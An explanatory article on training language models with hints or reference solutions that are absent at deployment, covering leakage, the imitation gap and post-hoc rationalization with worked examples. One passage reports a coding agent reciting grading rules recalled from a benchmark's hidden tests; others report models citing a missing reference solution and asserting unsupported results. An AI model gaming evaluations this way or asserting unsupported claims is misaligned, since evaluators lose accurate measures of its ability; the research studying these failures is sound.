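# Training on guided outputs: how models come to depend on hints they will not have at deployment

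## What is guided training data, and why might a model come to expect the guide?

Guided training data consists of answers that a person or a model produced with help that the trained model will not have at deployment. The help might be a worked solution, a hint, a document, a long set of instructions, or feedback on an earlier attempt. Researchers call all of this privileged information. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) traces the term to a 2009 theory by Vapnik and Vashist, in which a learner trains on triples: an ordinary input x, some extra information x*, and the correct output y. The finished predictor must be a function of x alone. *Quantifying the Value of Privileged Information Using a PAC-Bayesian Approach* (2026) explains that the extra information can therefore change how the learner arrives at its predictor, but not what the predictor can use after deployment.

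A language model writes differently when it can see a solution. A model trained on that text can learn to write as if it could see a solution, even when none is provided.

A language model works by next-token prediction, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A program draws one token from those probabilities and appends it to the text, and the cycle repeats. One complete answer sampled this way is a rollout. Training makes certain tokens more or less probable after certain texts, so what a model learns from an example depends on both the answer and the text before it. Developers have several ways of arranging the two.

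### One problem, written three ways

The left side of the equation x² − 5x + 6 = 0 factorises as (x − 2)(x − 3). *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses this factorisation as its example of a hint that gives away the critical step. Current models solve the equation easily, but here it stands in for a problem that the student (the model in training) cannot yet solve alone.

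| Format | Student's prompt during training | Answer that trains the student | Where the help is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept hint | Solve x² − 5x + 6 = 0. Hint: the left side equals (x − 2)(x − 3). | By the hint, x − 2 = 0 or x − 3 = 0. So x = 2 or x = 3. | In the student's own prompt |
| Deleted hint | Solve x² − 5x + 6 = 0. | The left side is (x − 2)(x − 3). So x = 2 or x = 3. | In an earlier prompt, which produced the answer and which the developer then threw away |
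| Informed scorer | Solve x² − 5x + 6 = 0. | I need two numbers with product 6 and sum 5. Maybe 1 and 6? No, that gives 7. It must be 2 and 3, so x = 2 or x = 3. | In the prompt of a teacher that scores each token the student wrote |

At deployment the prompt is the bare equation in every case.

### Why developers give help at all

The simplest reason to use guidance is that some problems are too hard to learn from without it. In reinforcement learning, the student writes its own answers and a checker rewards the correct ones, so a student that never succeeds gets no reward to learn from. In GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a widely used method of this kind, the student writes a group of rollouts for one problem, say eight. Each earns a reward of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each rollout's reward and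 divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the rollout's advantage, which sets how far to raise or lower the probability of its tokens. If two of the eight answers are correct, each correct rollout has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If none are correct, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the student learns nothing from the eight attempts. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) calls the set of such problems the dead zone.

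If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, a group of G rollouts contains both right and wrong answers with probability 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G. With p = 0.001 and G = 8, that probability is 0.8%. A hint that raises p to 0.5 raises it to 99%, which is the argument for keeping the hint in the prompt during training. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) adds a hint to the prompt when all of the student's rollouts fail, leaves the reward unchanged, and removes the hints at deployment. A hint can also be too strong, because the advantages are zero when every rollout succeeds, just as they are when every rollout fails.

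Hints that are later deleted help with a different shortage, that of good written answers. In supervised fine-tuning, a developer collects prompts with finished answers and trains the student to give each successive token of those answers a high probability. Someone has to write those answers, and Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *STaR* that paying people to write out their reasoning is expensive, and infeasible for every interesting problem. Final answers without reasoning are much easier to get. Their method therefore has the model write its own reasoning, and when the model gets a question wrong, the method adds the correct answer to the prompt as a hint and has the model reason towards it. One worked example in such a prompt asks where you put your grapes just before checking out, with "grocery cart" marked as correct. If the model's reasoning reaches the correct answer,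 the developer adds it to the training set and removes the hint, "as if the model had come up with the rationale without the hint".

*Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that some companies hide the reasoning of their strongest models. An outsider can see that such a model looked up a customer by email address and then fetched an order, but not why. Those recorded actions can still serve as a hint for a weaker model, which then has to supply the reasoning itself.

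### How a teacher scores an answer it did not write

The informed scorer addresses a weakness of rewards that come only at the end of a rollout. A student that answers "x = 1" learns that the rollout failed but not which line was wrong. Distillation gives a fuller signal by training the student to match a teacher's probabilities for the next token. In the version relevant here, the teacher provides these probabilities at each position in the student's own rollout. The teacher is usually a larger model, which takes more computing power to run. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with a copy of the student that has the solution in its prompt, a method called on-policy self-distillation. In the paper's illustration, the student's prompt asks only for the derivative of 3x² + 2x − 5 at x = 2. The teacher's prompt adds the worked solution, ending in 14, and an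 instruction to understand it and then solve the problem in its own way. The teacher only supplies a probability for each token that could come next in the student's text, and never writes the solution out.

The usual measure of the gap between the two sets of probabilities is the KL divergence. Go back to the quadratic and stop after the student's word "Maybe". Suppose (these numbers are invented) the student gives "1" and "2" a probability of 0.5 each, while the teacher, with the factors in its prompt, gives "1" only 0.1 and "2" the other 0.9. For each token, take the teacher's probability times the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's, and add up:

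0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37

The sum is zero when the teacher and student assign the same probabilities, and it grows as their probabilities differ more. Training reduces the sum by raising the student's probability for tokens where the teacher's is higher and lowering it for the others, so in this example the student's probability for "2" rises and its probability for "1" falls.

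Swapping the two models in the formula changes the result from 0.37 to 0.51 and also changes what the student learns. Robert and Qader explain that putting the teacher's probabilities first (forward KL) makes the student cover every option to which the teacher gives substantial probability. If the student's probabilities come first (reverse KL), the student tends to settle on one of those options. Zhao and colleagues mainly use forward KL. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, an introduction to distillation with an ordinary, uninformed teacher, uses reverse KL.

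### On-policy depends on the prompt

Training on the student's own rollouts is on-policy, and training on text from any other source is off-policy. Thinking Machines compare the options to learning chess. Off-policy distillation is like watching a grandmaster play excellent moves from positions a beginner seldom reaches. On-policy reinforcement learning is like playing without a coach and learning only who won. On-policy distillation adds a coach who grades every move the beginner makes. A student trained off-policy may make an early mistake that the teacher would never have made. It must then continue from text unlike any it trained on, and its errors compound with each token.

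An answer the student wrote is on-policy only if the student is also trained on it under the same prompt, because adding a hint to the equation changes the probabilities the student assigns to each token. Nath, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Guidance Accelerates Reinforcement Learning of Reasoning Models*, therefore treat rollouts written with guidance as off-policy, since the aim is good performance without it. They train the student on these rollouts under the bare prompt, and scale each token's update by the ratio of its probability under that prompt to its probability under the hinted one. Liao and colleagues instead keep the hint in place for the update, because they find the mismatch destabilising. Their training is then on-policy, but only for the hinted equation, which the student will never face in use, so a mismatch remains between training and deployment.

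### Three ways to fail on the bare problem

The trained student now gets a new equation, x² − 11x + 24 = 0, with no help. The right factors are (x − 3) and (x − 8).

The most conspicuous failure is citing material that is not there: "By the hint, x − 3 = 0 or x − 8 = 0." If the hint was kept in the prompt during training, the student may have earned its rewards with sentences of just that form. If the hint was deleted, the student can still learn to cite it when the developer overlooks a mention of it in the answer. More surprisingly, this can happen to a student that never had a hint in its prompt. *Self-Distilled RLVR* (Yang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) prints the output of a model trained with an informed scorer. Partway through a question about average prices, the output reads: "But wait, the reference solution says 'No', which contradicts my calculation." Only the teacher had a reference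 solution. Seeing it presumably led the teacher to give some probability to phrases that mention it, which the student then learned to match. Such traces are called leakage.

A less obvious failure is for the student to state or skip a step that only the hint justified. For example, it writes "The left side is (x − 4)(x − 6)" and reads off the wrong roots. The product of 4 and 6 is 24, as it should be, but their sum is 10 instead of 11. In the deleted-hint row of the table, the factorisation was justified when the answer was written, because the prompt contained it. With the hint deleted, the example shows a quadratic followed immediately by a confident factorisation, with no sign of where it came from. A student can learn that pattern without learning to factorise. Checking the training answers for correctness will not catch the problem, since the answer in the table is correct.

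The informed scorer can also cause this fault. A student that does not know the factors might sensibly write "Maybe 1 and 6? No, that gives 7", but a teacher that knows them is unlikely to write this, so its scores train the student to leave out the trial and the correction. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, describe the result as a confident style of reasoning that assumes information the student will not have. They argue that words like "wait" and "maybe" keep other possibilities open long enough for the model to notice a mistake.

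In the third failure, the student cannot solve the equation once the hint is gone, though its text may show no sign of this. In the kept-hint row, it starts from (x − 2)(x − 3) and is rewarded for reading off the two roots. It never has to find the factors, so training does not strengthen that skill. Xia and colleagues contrast this with the hint "try factoring the left-hand side", which names a strategy but leaves the factoring to the student. They propose measuring the difference by hint reliance, which is the log-probability of an answer with the hint in the prompt minus its log-probability without the hint. If a correct answer has probability 0.9 with the hint and 0.01 without, its hint reliance is ln 90, or about 4.5. If the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.1, it is about 0.7, and the student could plausibly have found that answer alone. This failure will not show up in scores collected with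 the hint in the prompt, so detecting it requires unguided evaluation, which tests the student on the problem without the hint.

None of the three is bound to happen. People often learn from worked solutions, and a student model that reads enough factorised quadratics may well learn to factorise. Much depends on whether the student can work out for itself what the guide supplied. If it can't, imitating a better-informed teacher lowers its performance, a loss known as the imitation gap. Teachers that see the answer have improved some students and made others worse.

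### The other meaning of contamination

In writing about language models, "contamination" usually refers to test questions. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) defines it as the appearance of benchmark examples in training data, whether word for word, in paraphrase or translation, or in discussions derived from them. This happens when web scrapers copy a benchmark's files, when blog posts and teaching materials repeat its questions, when fine-tuning sets include similar items, and when developers add benchmark examples on purpose. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) uses a narrower term, "benchleaking", for cases where a benchmark's own test examples enter training and the score reflects recall. Guided answers could reasonably be called contaminated too, since they carry something into training that does not belong in unaided work. In the literature on benchmarks,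 "leakage" means leaked test questions, while in work on guided training it means traces of the guide.

The two problems distort evaluation in opposite directions. If x² − 5x + 6 = 0 is on the test and its roots are in the training data, the student can recite them, and its score overstates its ability. Testing the student on a new equation reveals this. Dependence on a guide lowers the student's score on problems given without the guide, and it does so just as much on new equations as on old ones.

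Recalling a benchmark and expecting a guide can look alike from the outside. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes a coding agent, Kimi K3.1, that stated grading rules found only in a benchmark's hidden tests as though they were part of its instructions. This resembles the model that appealed to a missing reference solution. But the agent's rules were real rules from that specific test, and it kept applying them after researchers edited the task to contradict them, which points to recall of the test itself. The other model appealed to a kind of document that had always been in the teacher's prompt, not to a particular one. A developer who used a benchmark's answer key as a source of hints could cause both problems in one model.

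## Why can a student not simply copy a better-informed teacher?

A student that never sees the hint cannot adapt its behaviour to it. If the teacher would write different things under different hints, the student's closest imitation is a mixture of them, weighted by how likely each hint is given what the student sees. Whether that mixture is any good depends on the task. Researchers in robotics and reinforcement learning met this problem years before anyone trained language models this way, and their examples are easier to picture.

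### The lighthouse

*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that starts in the middle of a corridor with a goal at one end. The teacher knows which end and walks straight to it, but the student sees only the squares near itself.

If the corridor has ten squares on each side of the start and the student can see one square ahead (the sizes are illustrative), a sensible student would pick a direction, walk nine steps until that end comes into view, and turn round if the goal is not there. This takes 10 steps if the first direction is correct and 28 if it is wrong, an average of 19. The teacher knows where the goal is, so it always takes 10. Because it never walks the wrong way or turns round, its behaviour does not show the student how to search.

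Suppose the student is trained to match the teacher's action on every square. In the middle of the corridor, the student cannot tell which way the goal lies, and it is on the left in half of the training episodes and on the right in the other half. The student therefore learns to step left or right with probability 0.5 each, and it chooses again at random at every step until it can see an end of the corridor. This random walk takes an average of 81 steps to bring an end into view and 91 in total to reach the goal. The training has not gone wrong in any ordinary sense, because no other policy based on what the student sees would match the teacher better.

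Weihs and colleagues prove in general that, among policies that depend only on the student's observations, the one with the lowest imitation loss gives each action the teacher's average probability for it across all situations that look the same to the student. They use "imitation gap" to mean the difference between this policy and the teacher's, not the resulting loss in performance.

Copying the teacher's average behaviour can do much more harm than slowing the student down. In another example, the agent faces four doors. The first gives 1 point but needs a long code, which the agent can find only by trial and error. Of the other three, one gives 2 points and two lose 2 points, and only the teacher knows which is which. The teacher always opens the door that gives 2 points. A student that imitates it opens one of those three at random and loses two thirds of a point on average, when it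 could have learnt the code and gained 1 point. Switching to reward-based training afterwards does not easily fix this, because the student has to stop choosing those three doors and then find the code by chance.

In both examples, the student needs to take an action that an informed teacher has no reason to take. Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues (2024), in *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap*, isolate this problem in a version of an old puzzle. A player chooses between two doors, one hiding gold and the other a tiger, and can listen first for a small penalty. The expert knows where the tiger is, so it never listens. If listening is reliable and later rewards are not discounted, a student that listened would score 9, while one that copies the expert's choice of door, which looks random to the student, averages −45.

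The same thing happens to large models. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You LEAP*, studied models that answer questions about images and can zoom in with a tool. During training, the teacher received an enlarged crop of the relevant part of the image, so it didn't need to zoom. The original model used the tool on every question, while four publicly released students of such teachers used it on between 7% and 59% of questions. The students still found the right region when the researchers forced them to zoom, so they could still use the tool but did so less often. They also agreed with false statements about the image 14 to 28 percentage points more often than the original model did.

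### Copying recordings of the teacher instead

In the corridor, the random walk arises because the teacher gives advice on whatever square the student reaches. This is on-policy training, and it does not close the gap. *RAIL* (2026), which presents a method for making teachers easier to imitate, compares imitation from recordings with DAgger, an older method that trains the student on the actions the teacher would take in states the student has reached. DAgger reduced the errors caused by straying from the teacher's path, but the information mismatch remained because the student was still learning from a teacher that knew more.

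A student that trains only on recordings of the teacher's walks through the corridor, and that remembers its own steps, fails in a different way. In the recordings, a walk that begins with a step to the right always continues to the right. The student therefore picks its first step at random and keeps going in that direction, even though it has no information about where the goal is. This is a decent way to search this corridor until the student reaches an empty end, which never happens in the recordings.

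Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, use the term self-delusion for a model's mistake of treating its own actions as evidence about facts it cannot see. In their example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog, and an expert who knows which is which always opens the box with the prize. A model learns from records that leave out what the expert knew and show the expert opening each box half the time and always finding the prize. When the model acts for itself, it opens a box at random and then predicts a prize with certainty, although the true chance is one half. The expert's choice was evidence of where the prize was only because the expert knew the arrangement, which the model does not. The correct calculation treats the model's choice as an intervention, which gives no information about where the prize is.

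Written solutions have the same structure. If every factorisation in the training answers came from a writer who had it in the prompt, then a stated factorisation is always correct in that data. A student that wrongly guesses (x − 4)(x − 6) for x² − 11x + 24 reads its guess back as context for the next token, and its training favours continuing as if the guess were correct. Ortega and colleagues show that supervised training can instead teach a model to draw no conclusions from its own actions, provided the error signals are counterfactual, meaning that they are based on what the expert would have done at a point the model reached by itself. On-policy teachers supply such signals, so they can remove the delusion, but the student can still end up learning the average.

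### The same result for tokens

Yang and colleagues, whose model appealed to a missing reference solution, derive the averaging result for on-policy self-distillation. Fix a problem and the text so far. Write P_T(v | r) for the probability the teacher gives token v when its prompt contains hint r, and P_S(v) for the student's probability, which cannot depend on r. Let P̄(v) be the teacher's probability averaged over the hints that might have gone with this problem. For a single hint, the distillation loss is the sum over tokens of

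P_T(v | r) × ln [P_T(v | r) / P_S(v)].

The ratio inside the logarithm factors into two:

P_T(v | r) / P_S(v) = [P_T(v | r) / P̄(v)] × [P̄(v) / P_S(v)].

The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so the loss splits into two parts, which can be averaged over the hints separately. The part with P_T(v | r) / P̄(v) is the average KL divergence between the teacher under a particular hint and the averaged teacher. This is the definition of the mutual information between the next token and the hint, a measure of how much knowing one tells you about the other. In the part with P̄(v) / P_S(v), the logarithm does not involve the hint at all, so averaging simply turns the weight P_T(v | r) into P̄(v). What is left is the KL divergence between the averaged teacher and the student. Altogether:

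average distillation loss = KL(P̄ ‖ P_S) + mutual information between token and hint.

Only the KL term depends on the student, so training the student cannot change the mutual information. Training can bring the KL term, which Yang and colleagues call the ideal loss, to zero by making the student equal to the averaged teacher.

Suppose there are two equally likely hints, one favouring the token "2" and the other "1", and the teacher assigns probability 0.9 to the token its hint favours and 0.1 to the other.

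| Student's probability for "2" | Loss when the hint favours "2" | Loss when the hint favours "1" | Average loss | Part that training can remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 1.76 | 0.88 | 0.51 |
| 0.7 | 0.12 | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0 |

A student that copies one of the two teachers exactly does worst of the three. The best it can do is assign a probability of 0.5, which leaves a loss of about 0.37 nats (units of loss measured with natural logarithms). If the teacher put all its probability on the matching token, the minimum loss would rise to ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. If the teacher ignored its hint, the minimum would be zero.

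The student in the bottom row is also less certain than either teacher it learnt from. Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026), in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, prove that the entropy of a mixture of teachers, a measure of how spread out its probabilities are, is never below the teachers' average entropy. When they trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters, its entropy reached 0.70 under ordinary self-distillation, but 0.49 when they trained mostly on rollouts with a correct final answer, where the reference solution had less effect on the teacher.

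*PAST* (Feng, Feng and Chen, 2026) proves the same decomposition and extends it to students that cannot represent every possible policy. The training target is the averaged teacher whatever the student's capacity, but a limited student matches it less closely.

The algebra assumes plain forward KL, but methods used in practice can differ. Zhao and colleagues cap how much any one vocabulary item can add to the loss. Hossain and colleagues calculate that at the usual setting the cap removes 94% to 97% of the positive part of the loss, and that it can reverse the direction in which training moves a capped token's raw score. With reverse KL, the best student is a geometric mean of the teachers instead of an arithmetic one. In the example, that is still 0.5, with 0.51 nats left over.

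### What survives the averaging

Averaging the teacher's advice over the possible hints removes whatever depends on the hint, and in the extreme case this leaves nothing to learn. Feng and colleagues prove that a teacher can succeed every time and still teach the student nothing, if it can see parts of the student's answer that come after the token it is scoring. Suppose the task is to write ten binary digits that all agree, and the student writes digits at random. The student succeeds on average once in 512 attempts. A teacher that knows the student's last digit can recommend that digit at every position and always succeed. But at any earlier position, the last digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the averaged advice is to choose between them with equal probability, as the student already does.

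At the other extreme, the student can fully learn whatever the teacher does under every hint, so it can gain from a teacher it cannot fully copy. For example, seeing a solution may make the teacher more likely to factorise a quadratic than to try numbers at random. The student can use this preference because it does not depend on which factors the solution contains. According to Feng and colleagues, the averaged teacher helps at a given point if it moves probability towards tokens from which the current student is more likely to finish correctly.

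A student also copies a teacher's bad habits when those habits don't depend on the content of the teacher's extra information. The teacher in Dai and colleagues' study skips the zoom whatever the crop shows. A teacher with a worked solution can skip the trial and error whatever the solution is. In the corridor example, the teacher doesn't search in either version of the task, so averaging over the two versions doesn't remove the habit.

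### Does the loss floor cause leakage?

Yang and colleagues think it does, but the proof covers only part of their argument. The mutual information does not depend on the student's parameters, so its gradient is zero. Training therefore moves the student, averaged over all hints, exactly as the ideal loss would, and they call the expected gradient benign.

In practice, an optimiser updates the student on a small batch of problems, each with one hint, rather than on the average over hints. In the example above, a student at 0.6 gets a push of +0.3 when the hint favours "2" and −0.5 when it favours "1", and the average of −0.1 moves it back towards 0.5. At 0.5 the pushes are +0.4 and −0.4, which cancel on average, so the only training signal left is the individual pushes. Yang and colleagues argue that these accumulate until the student's parameters encode a link from each problem to its solution,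 and that this causes leakage.

The existence of the leftover pushes follows from the algebra, but the claim that they accumulate rests on a prose argument. (The published formula for their variance omits the cross terms between tokens, an omission acknowledged in the appendix, but this does not affect the argument here.) Yang and colleagues found that references to a missing solution rose over 100 training steps, while accuracy peaked within 10 to 20 steps and then fell. They did not measure memorisation, which could be tested by checking whether the trained model reproduces the reference solutions of its training problems and whether it leaks more on those problems than on new ones. *DemoPSD* (2026), a later paper on self-distillation, nonetheless presents the whole chain as established, including the encoded link between problem and solution.

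A student could in principle memorise the solutions, because a training set usually pairs each problem with one fixed solution. If it saw the same pair many times, it could learn to act as if the solution were in view and push its training loss below the supposed floor. But memorisation probably needs that repetition. Yang and colleagues' main experiments used batches of 256 problems from a set of 123,000. If the runs in which they counted leakage used the same settings, 100 steps covered about 26,000 problems, and the student saw none of them twice in an ordinary pass through the data.

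The student may learn to write "the reference solution says" simply because the teacher mentions its solution whatever the solution contains, even without noise or memorisation. Suppose the teacher uses the phrase with probability 0.02 under every hint. The averaged teacher then also uses it with probability 0.02, and the ideal loss trains the student to match that. What the solution supposedly says varies with the hint, so the student has only the average to learn from and must fill in something plausible. If this is right, the expected gradient is benign only relative to the ideal loss, which is already a bad target. This explanation is incomplete, because a student that merely approached the teacher's rate should level off, while the counts kept rising. However, the teacher in the main experiments was a copy of the student refreshed every ten steps, so it could assign a higher probability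 to the phrase once the student had picked it up.

Yang and colleagues have better evidence that the gap between teacher and student has a floor. The gap shrank steadily during training when the teacher was a larger model that saw no more than the student. When the teacher was a copy of the student with extra information, the gap dipped and then stayed near its starting level. Mutual information may not account for all of that plateau. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model that Hossain and colleagues studied, the content of the reference solution produced only about 30% of the initial gap, and most of the rest came from differences in prompt format.

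Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DAPD*, tested more directly whether information asymmetry is a cause. They counted answers in which a model asserts a result without support and builds a derivation around it. Across five model sizes, ordinary self-distillation raised the number of these from 13 to 37 per 10,000 answers, while average accuracy on competition mathematics fell from 59.6% to 53.2%. They then kept the teacher unchanged and put the student's own completed answer into the student's prompt, so that both could see a full answer while predicting each token. Late in training, this produced 45% fewer unsupported claims than the ordinary method and 6.2 points higher accuracy.

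That is good evidence that the mismatch matters, but the intervention also changes how training affects the student's behaviour when it sees only the problem. The student in the altered run trains with an answer in view, so training affects that behaviour only indirectly, through shared parameters. The 6.2-point gain returns accuracy almost exactly to its starting level, which we would also expect if the intervention had mainly prevented training from changing how the student behaves without the answer.

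### Hidden information in prediction

In the older literature on privileged information, the extra information does less damage and brings less benefit. Vapnik and Vashist developed their theory, learning using privileged information, for support vector machines, which classify examples by drawing a boundary between two classes. The learner uses the extra information to estimate how far each training example lies on the wrong side of the best boundary, so it can tell hard examples from easy ones. Vapnik and Izmailov later showed that if the learner knew these distances exactly, its error bound could shrink like 1/n instead of 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples. For 10,000 examples, that is 0.0001 instead of 0.01, before constants.

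Lopez-Paz and colleagues then combined this idea with distillation. In their method, generalized distillation, a teacher learns to predict labels from the ordinary input and the privileged information. A student that receives only the ordinary input learns from a blend of the true labels and the teacher's probabilities. On-policy self-distillation uses the same arrangement, with tokens in place of labels.

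Provodin, van den Akker and colleagues (2025) reviewed the theory in *Rethinking Knowledge Transfer in Learning Using Privileged Information* and found that it gives little guidance on when such transfer should work. Some analyses assume that transfer occurs, while others prove it for special cases, such as simple linear models, or under conditions that are hard to check. A bound like Vapnik and Izmailov's requires a teacher that can supply the true distances, which is unlikely in practice.

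Provodin and colleagues also reran the best-known experiments. Lopez-Paz and colleagues had reported that privileged information raised accuracy from 88% to 95% on an artificial task with 200 training examples. With 1,000 examples an ordinary model reached 94%, and with 2,000 the difference disappeared. In a test on handwritten digits, the teacher received full 28-by-28-pixel images and the student received the same images shrunk to 7 by 7. The student did better than an ordinary model after 50 passes through the data, but not when both trained for longer. Another method worked about as well with zeros in place of the privileged information. On four real datasets, from fields including online retail and healthcare, the methods did no better than a model without privileged information.

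The averaging result explains why hidden information mostly makes no difference here but is harmful in the corridor. A forecaster who cannot know whether a cold front has arrived can do no better than average the forecasts for the two cases, weighted by their probabilities. A classifier likewise loses nothing by averaging over what it cannot see, and with enough data it learns the same average from the labels alone. An agent in a corridor, however, has to choose a route, and the average of two good routes can be a bad one. A language model is trained as a predictor, but at deployment its predictions become its actions.

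Provodin and colleagues tested classifiers and regression models, not language models, so their result is a reason to expect less from privileged information in language models, but it doesn't prove that it can't help. The result also doesn't rule out a benefit when data is scarce or training is short, and developers who use hints on hard problems are in a similar situation.

### Information the student can reconstruct

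Robert and Qader borrow a criterion from robotics, by which privileged information is safe if the student can reconstruct it from what it perceives at deployment, and harmful if the student has to presuppose or memorise it. In the decomposition, if the student can work out the hint, no uncertainty about the hint remains, so the mutual information is zero and the averaged teacher is the same as the original teacher.

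*Learning by Cheating*, a project in autonomous driving, first trains an agent that is given the exact layout of the scene, including the positions of things a real car would have to detect. A second agent, which has only a camera, then learns to imitate the first. This works because the camera image shows most of what the first agent was given. If another car is braking ahead, both agents have the information they need to brake.

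Rapid Motor Adaptation trains walking robots to handle conditions that no single observation reveals, such as how slippery the ground is. In simulation, the controller receives this information directly. The robot then learns to estimate it from its recent movements, so it only has to act on information for which it has evidence. For example, a foot that slides further than expected is a sign of low friction.

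*Racing the Clock* (2026), on robots that search a building for an object within a time limit, applies the same reasoning to the choice of teacher. The planner that supplies the training actions does not use the contents of rooms it has not yet revealed, so it has to explore as the student will. The two still differ somewhat, because the planner reads room types from the simulator and the student must infer them from video. In a two-dimensional version of the lighthouse, Weihs and colleagues also found that students learnt best from teachers whose field of view was closest to their own.

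The criterion is hard to apply because a student may be unable to use information that is present in its input. In Dai and colleagues' study, the teacher saw a crop of the student's own image, so the student had every pixel the teacher had. But the relevant region typically filled 1.1% of the student's visual tokens and 68% of the teacher's. On multiple-choice questions, the original model scored 50.6% with the full image and 77.2% with the crop.

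Mathematics is the extreme case. The factors of x² − 11x + 24 follow from the equation, so a worked solution always passes the test in principle. Whether it passes in practice depends on whether the student can solve the problem, which is what the training was meant to teach. Hossain and colleagues measured this variation by cutting students' rollouts off partway and having the model continue with and without the reference solution. When the original rollout had ended in a wrong answer, the 1.7-billion-parameter model reached the right one 37% of the time alone and 77% of the time with the solution. The figures for a 4-billion-parameter model were 50% and 67%. When the original rollout had ended correctly, the smaller model succeeded 95% of the time alone and 99% with the solution. The solution's effect can therefore range from negligible to decisive depending on the attempt, and it shrinks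 as the student improves.

A student cannot learn to work out a fact that the prompt does not determine. For example, a model cannot work out a customer's order history from the customer's question, no matter how capable it is. A student that has learnt to answer as though it had read the history can only guess what was in it.

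## What does a model learn when the hint is deleted and the guided answer is kept?

The simplest way to use a guide is to delete it once the answer is written, then fine-tune the student to give that answer to the bare problem. Developers usually keep only the correct answers. Experiments from 2026 show that training on correct guided answers can still make the student much worse.

### Justifying an answer already known

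The best-known early example is the step in STaR where the model justifies the correct answer to a question it got wrong. Zelikman and colleagues called this step rationalization and found that it helped GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, accuracy was 72.5% with rationalization and 68.8% without. On grade-school word problems, accuracy rose only from 10.1% to 10.7%, but the justifications covered just 0.5% of the training problems there. The effect was most striking in addition, where accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1% to 32% after one round of training.

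Some of the model's correct answers came with reasoning that didn't justify them. In one common pattern, the model wrote that the answer must have a certain property, asserted that its chosen option had it, and concluded that the option was correct, without explaining why the option had the property. Checking only the final answer would not catch this. Addition leaves less room for such reasoning, because the model wrote out the digits and carries line by line, and a wrong line nearly always led to a wrong sum. A justification therefore had to contain much the same work as a derivation.

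Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, isolated the effect of training on guided answers with the hint deleted. They took 935 mathematics problems that Qwen3-8B, a model that reasons at length before answering, could solve under two prompts. One prompt contained only the problem, and the other added the correct answer and asked for reasoning that arrives at it. They kept only correct solutions and trained one copy of the model on each set, giving both copies only the problem as the prompt. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the copy trained on unguided solutions scored 95.1%, about the same as before training, while the copy trained on guided solutions scored 78.9%. On the harder problems of the AIME, an American high-school competition, they scored 71.7% and 44.4% respectively.

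The answer appeared in the first fifth of the reasoning in 47% of the guided solutions, compared with 27% of the unguided ones. The student trained on the guided solutions learned to answer early too, and did so on new problems, where an answer stated that early is usually a guess. When this student was wrong on MATH-500, it had stated its answer in the first fifth of its reasoning 74% of the time, compared with 45% when it was right.

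When guided solutions gave the answer early, a single line in each caused most of the drop in the student's accuracy. Lee and colleagues took the 438 guided solutions that did this and deleted the line where the answer first appeared, typically 1.4% of the solution. A student trained on the original versions scored 64.2% on MATH-500, one trained on the edited versions scored 88.8%, and one trained on unguided solutions to the same problems scored 94.0%.

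Showing the model the answer did little harm unless the prompt also asked it to reason towards that answer. When the prompt showed the answer but told the model to derive the solution before stating the answer, the loss shrank from 16.2 points to 4.3. Two more neutral instructions reduced it to 1.3 and 0.7 points.

The size of the loss also depended on the model and the task. Across eight models, training on guided solutions gave scores 1.2 to 29.8 points lower than training on unguided ones. For one of these models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, guided solutions raised the score from 79.6% to 82.4%, while unguided solutions raised it to 89.7%. There was no loss on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and science, which may help explain the gain that Zelikman and colleagues saw on CommonsenseQA. Lee and colleagues also tested STaR's arrangement, in which the model sees the answer only for problems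 it has failed. Adding the solutions produced this way lowered accuracy by 4.0 points compared with leaving them out.

### Telling the writer to hide the answer

Telling the writing model not to give the answer away, in order to prevent early answers, can backfire, as Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*. They measured how strongly a visible answer steers the writer by comparing its uncertainty about each next token with and without the answer in its prompt. When told not to reveal the answer until the end, the writer used slightly fewer of the answer's words, but the answer's influence on its choice of tokens rose by about a tenth. The writer has to keep track of the answer to avoid revealing it, and Peng and colleagues compare the effect to telling people not to think of a white bear.

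This is hard to reconcile with the success of the instruction to derive first, which asks for nearly the same thing. The results may differ because the two writers saw different amounts of help. In the mathematics experiment, the visible answer was typically a number or a short expression. Peng and colleagues showed the writer a whole response to a user's request and asked it to supply the reasoning behind it, so the prompt gave the writer far more to use.

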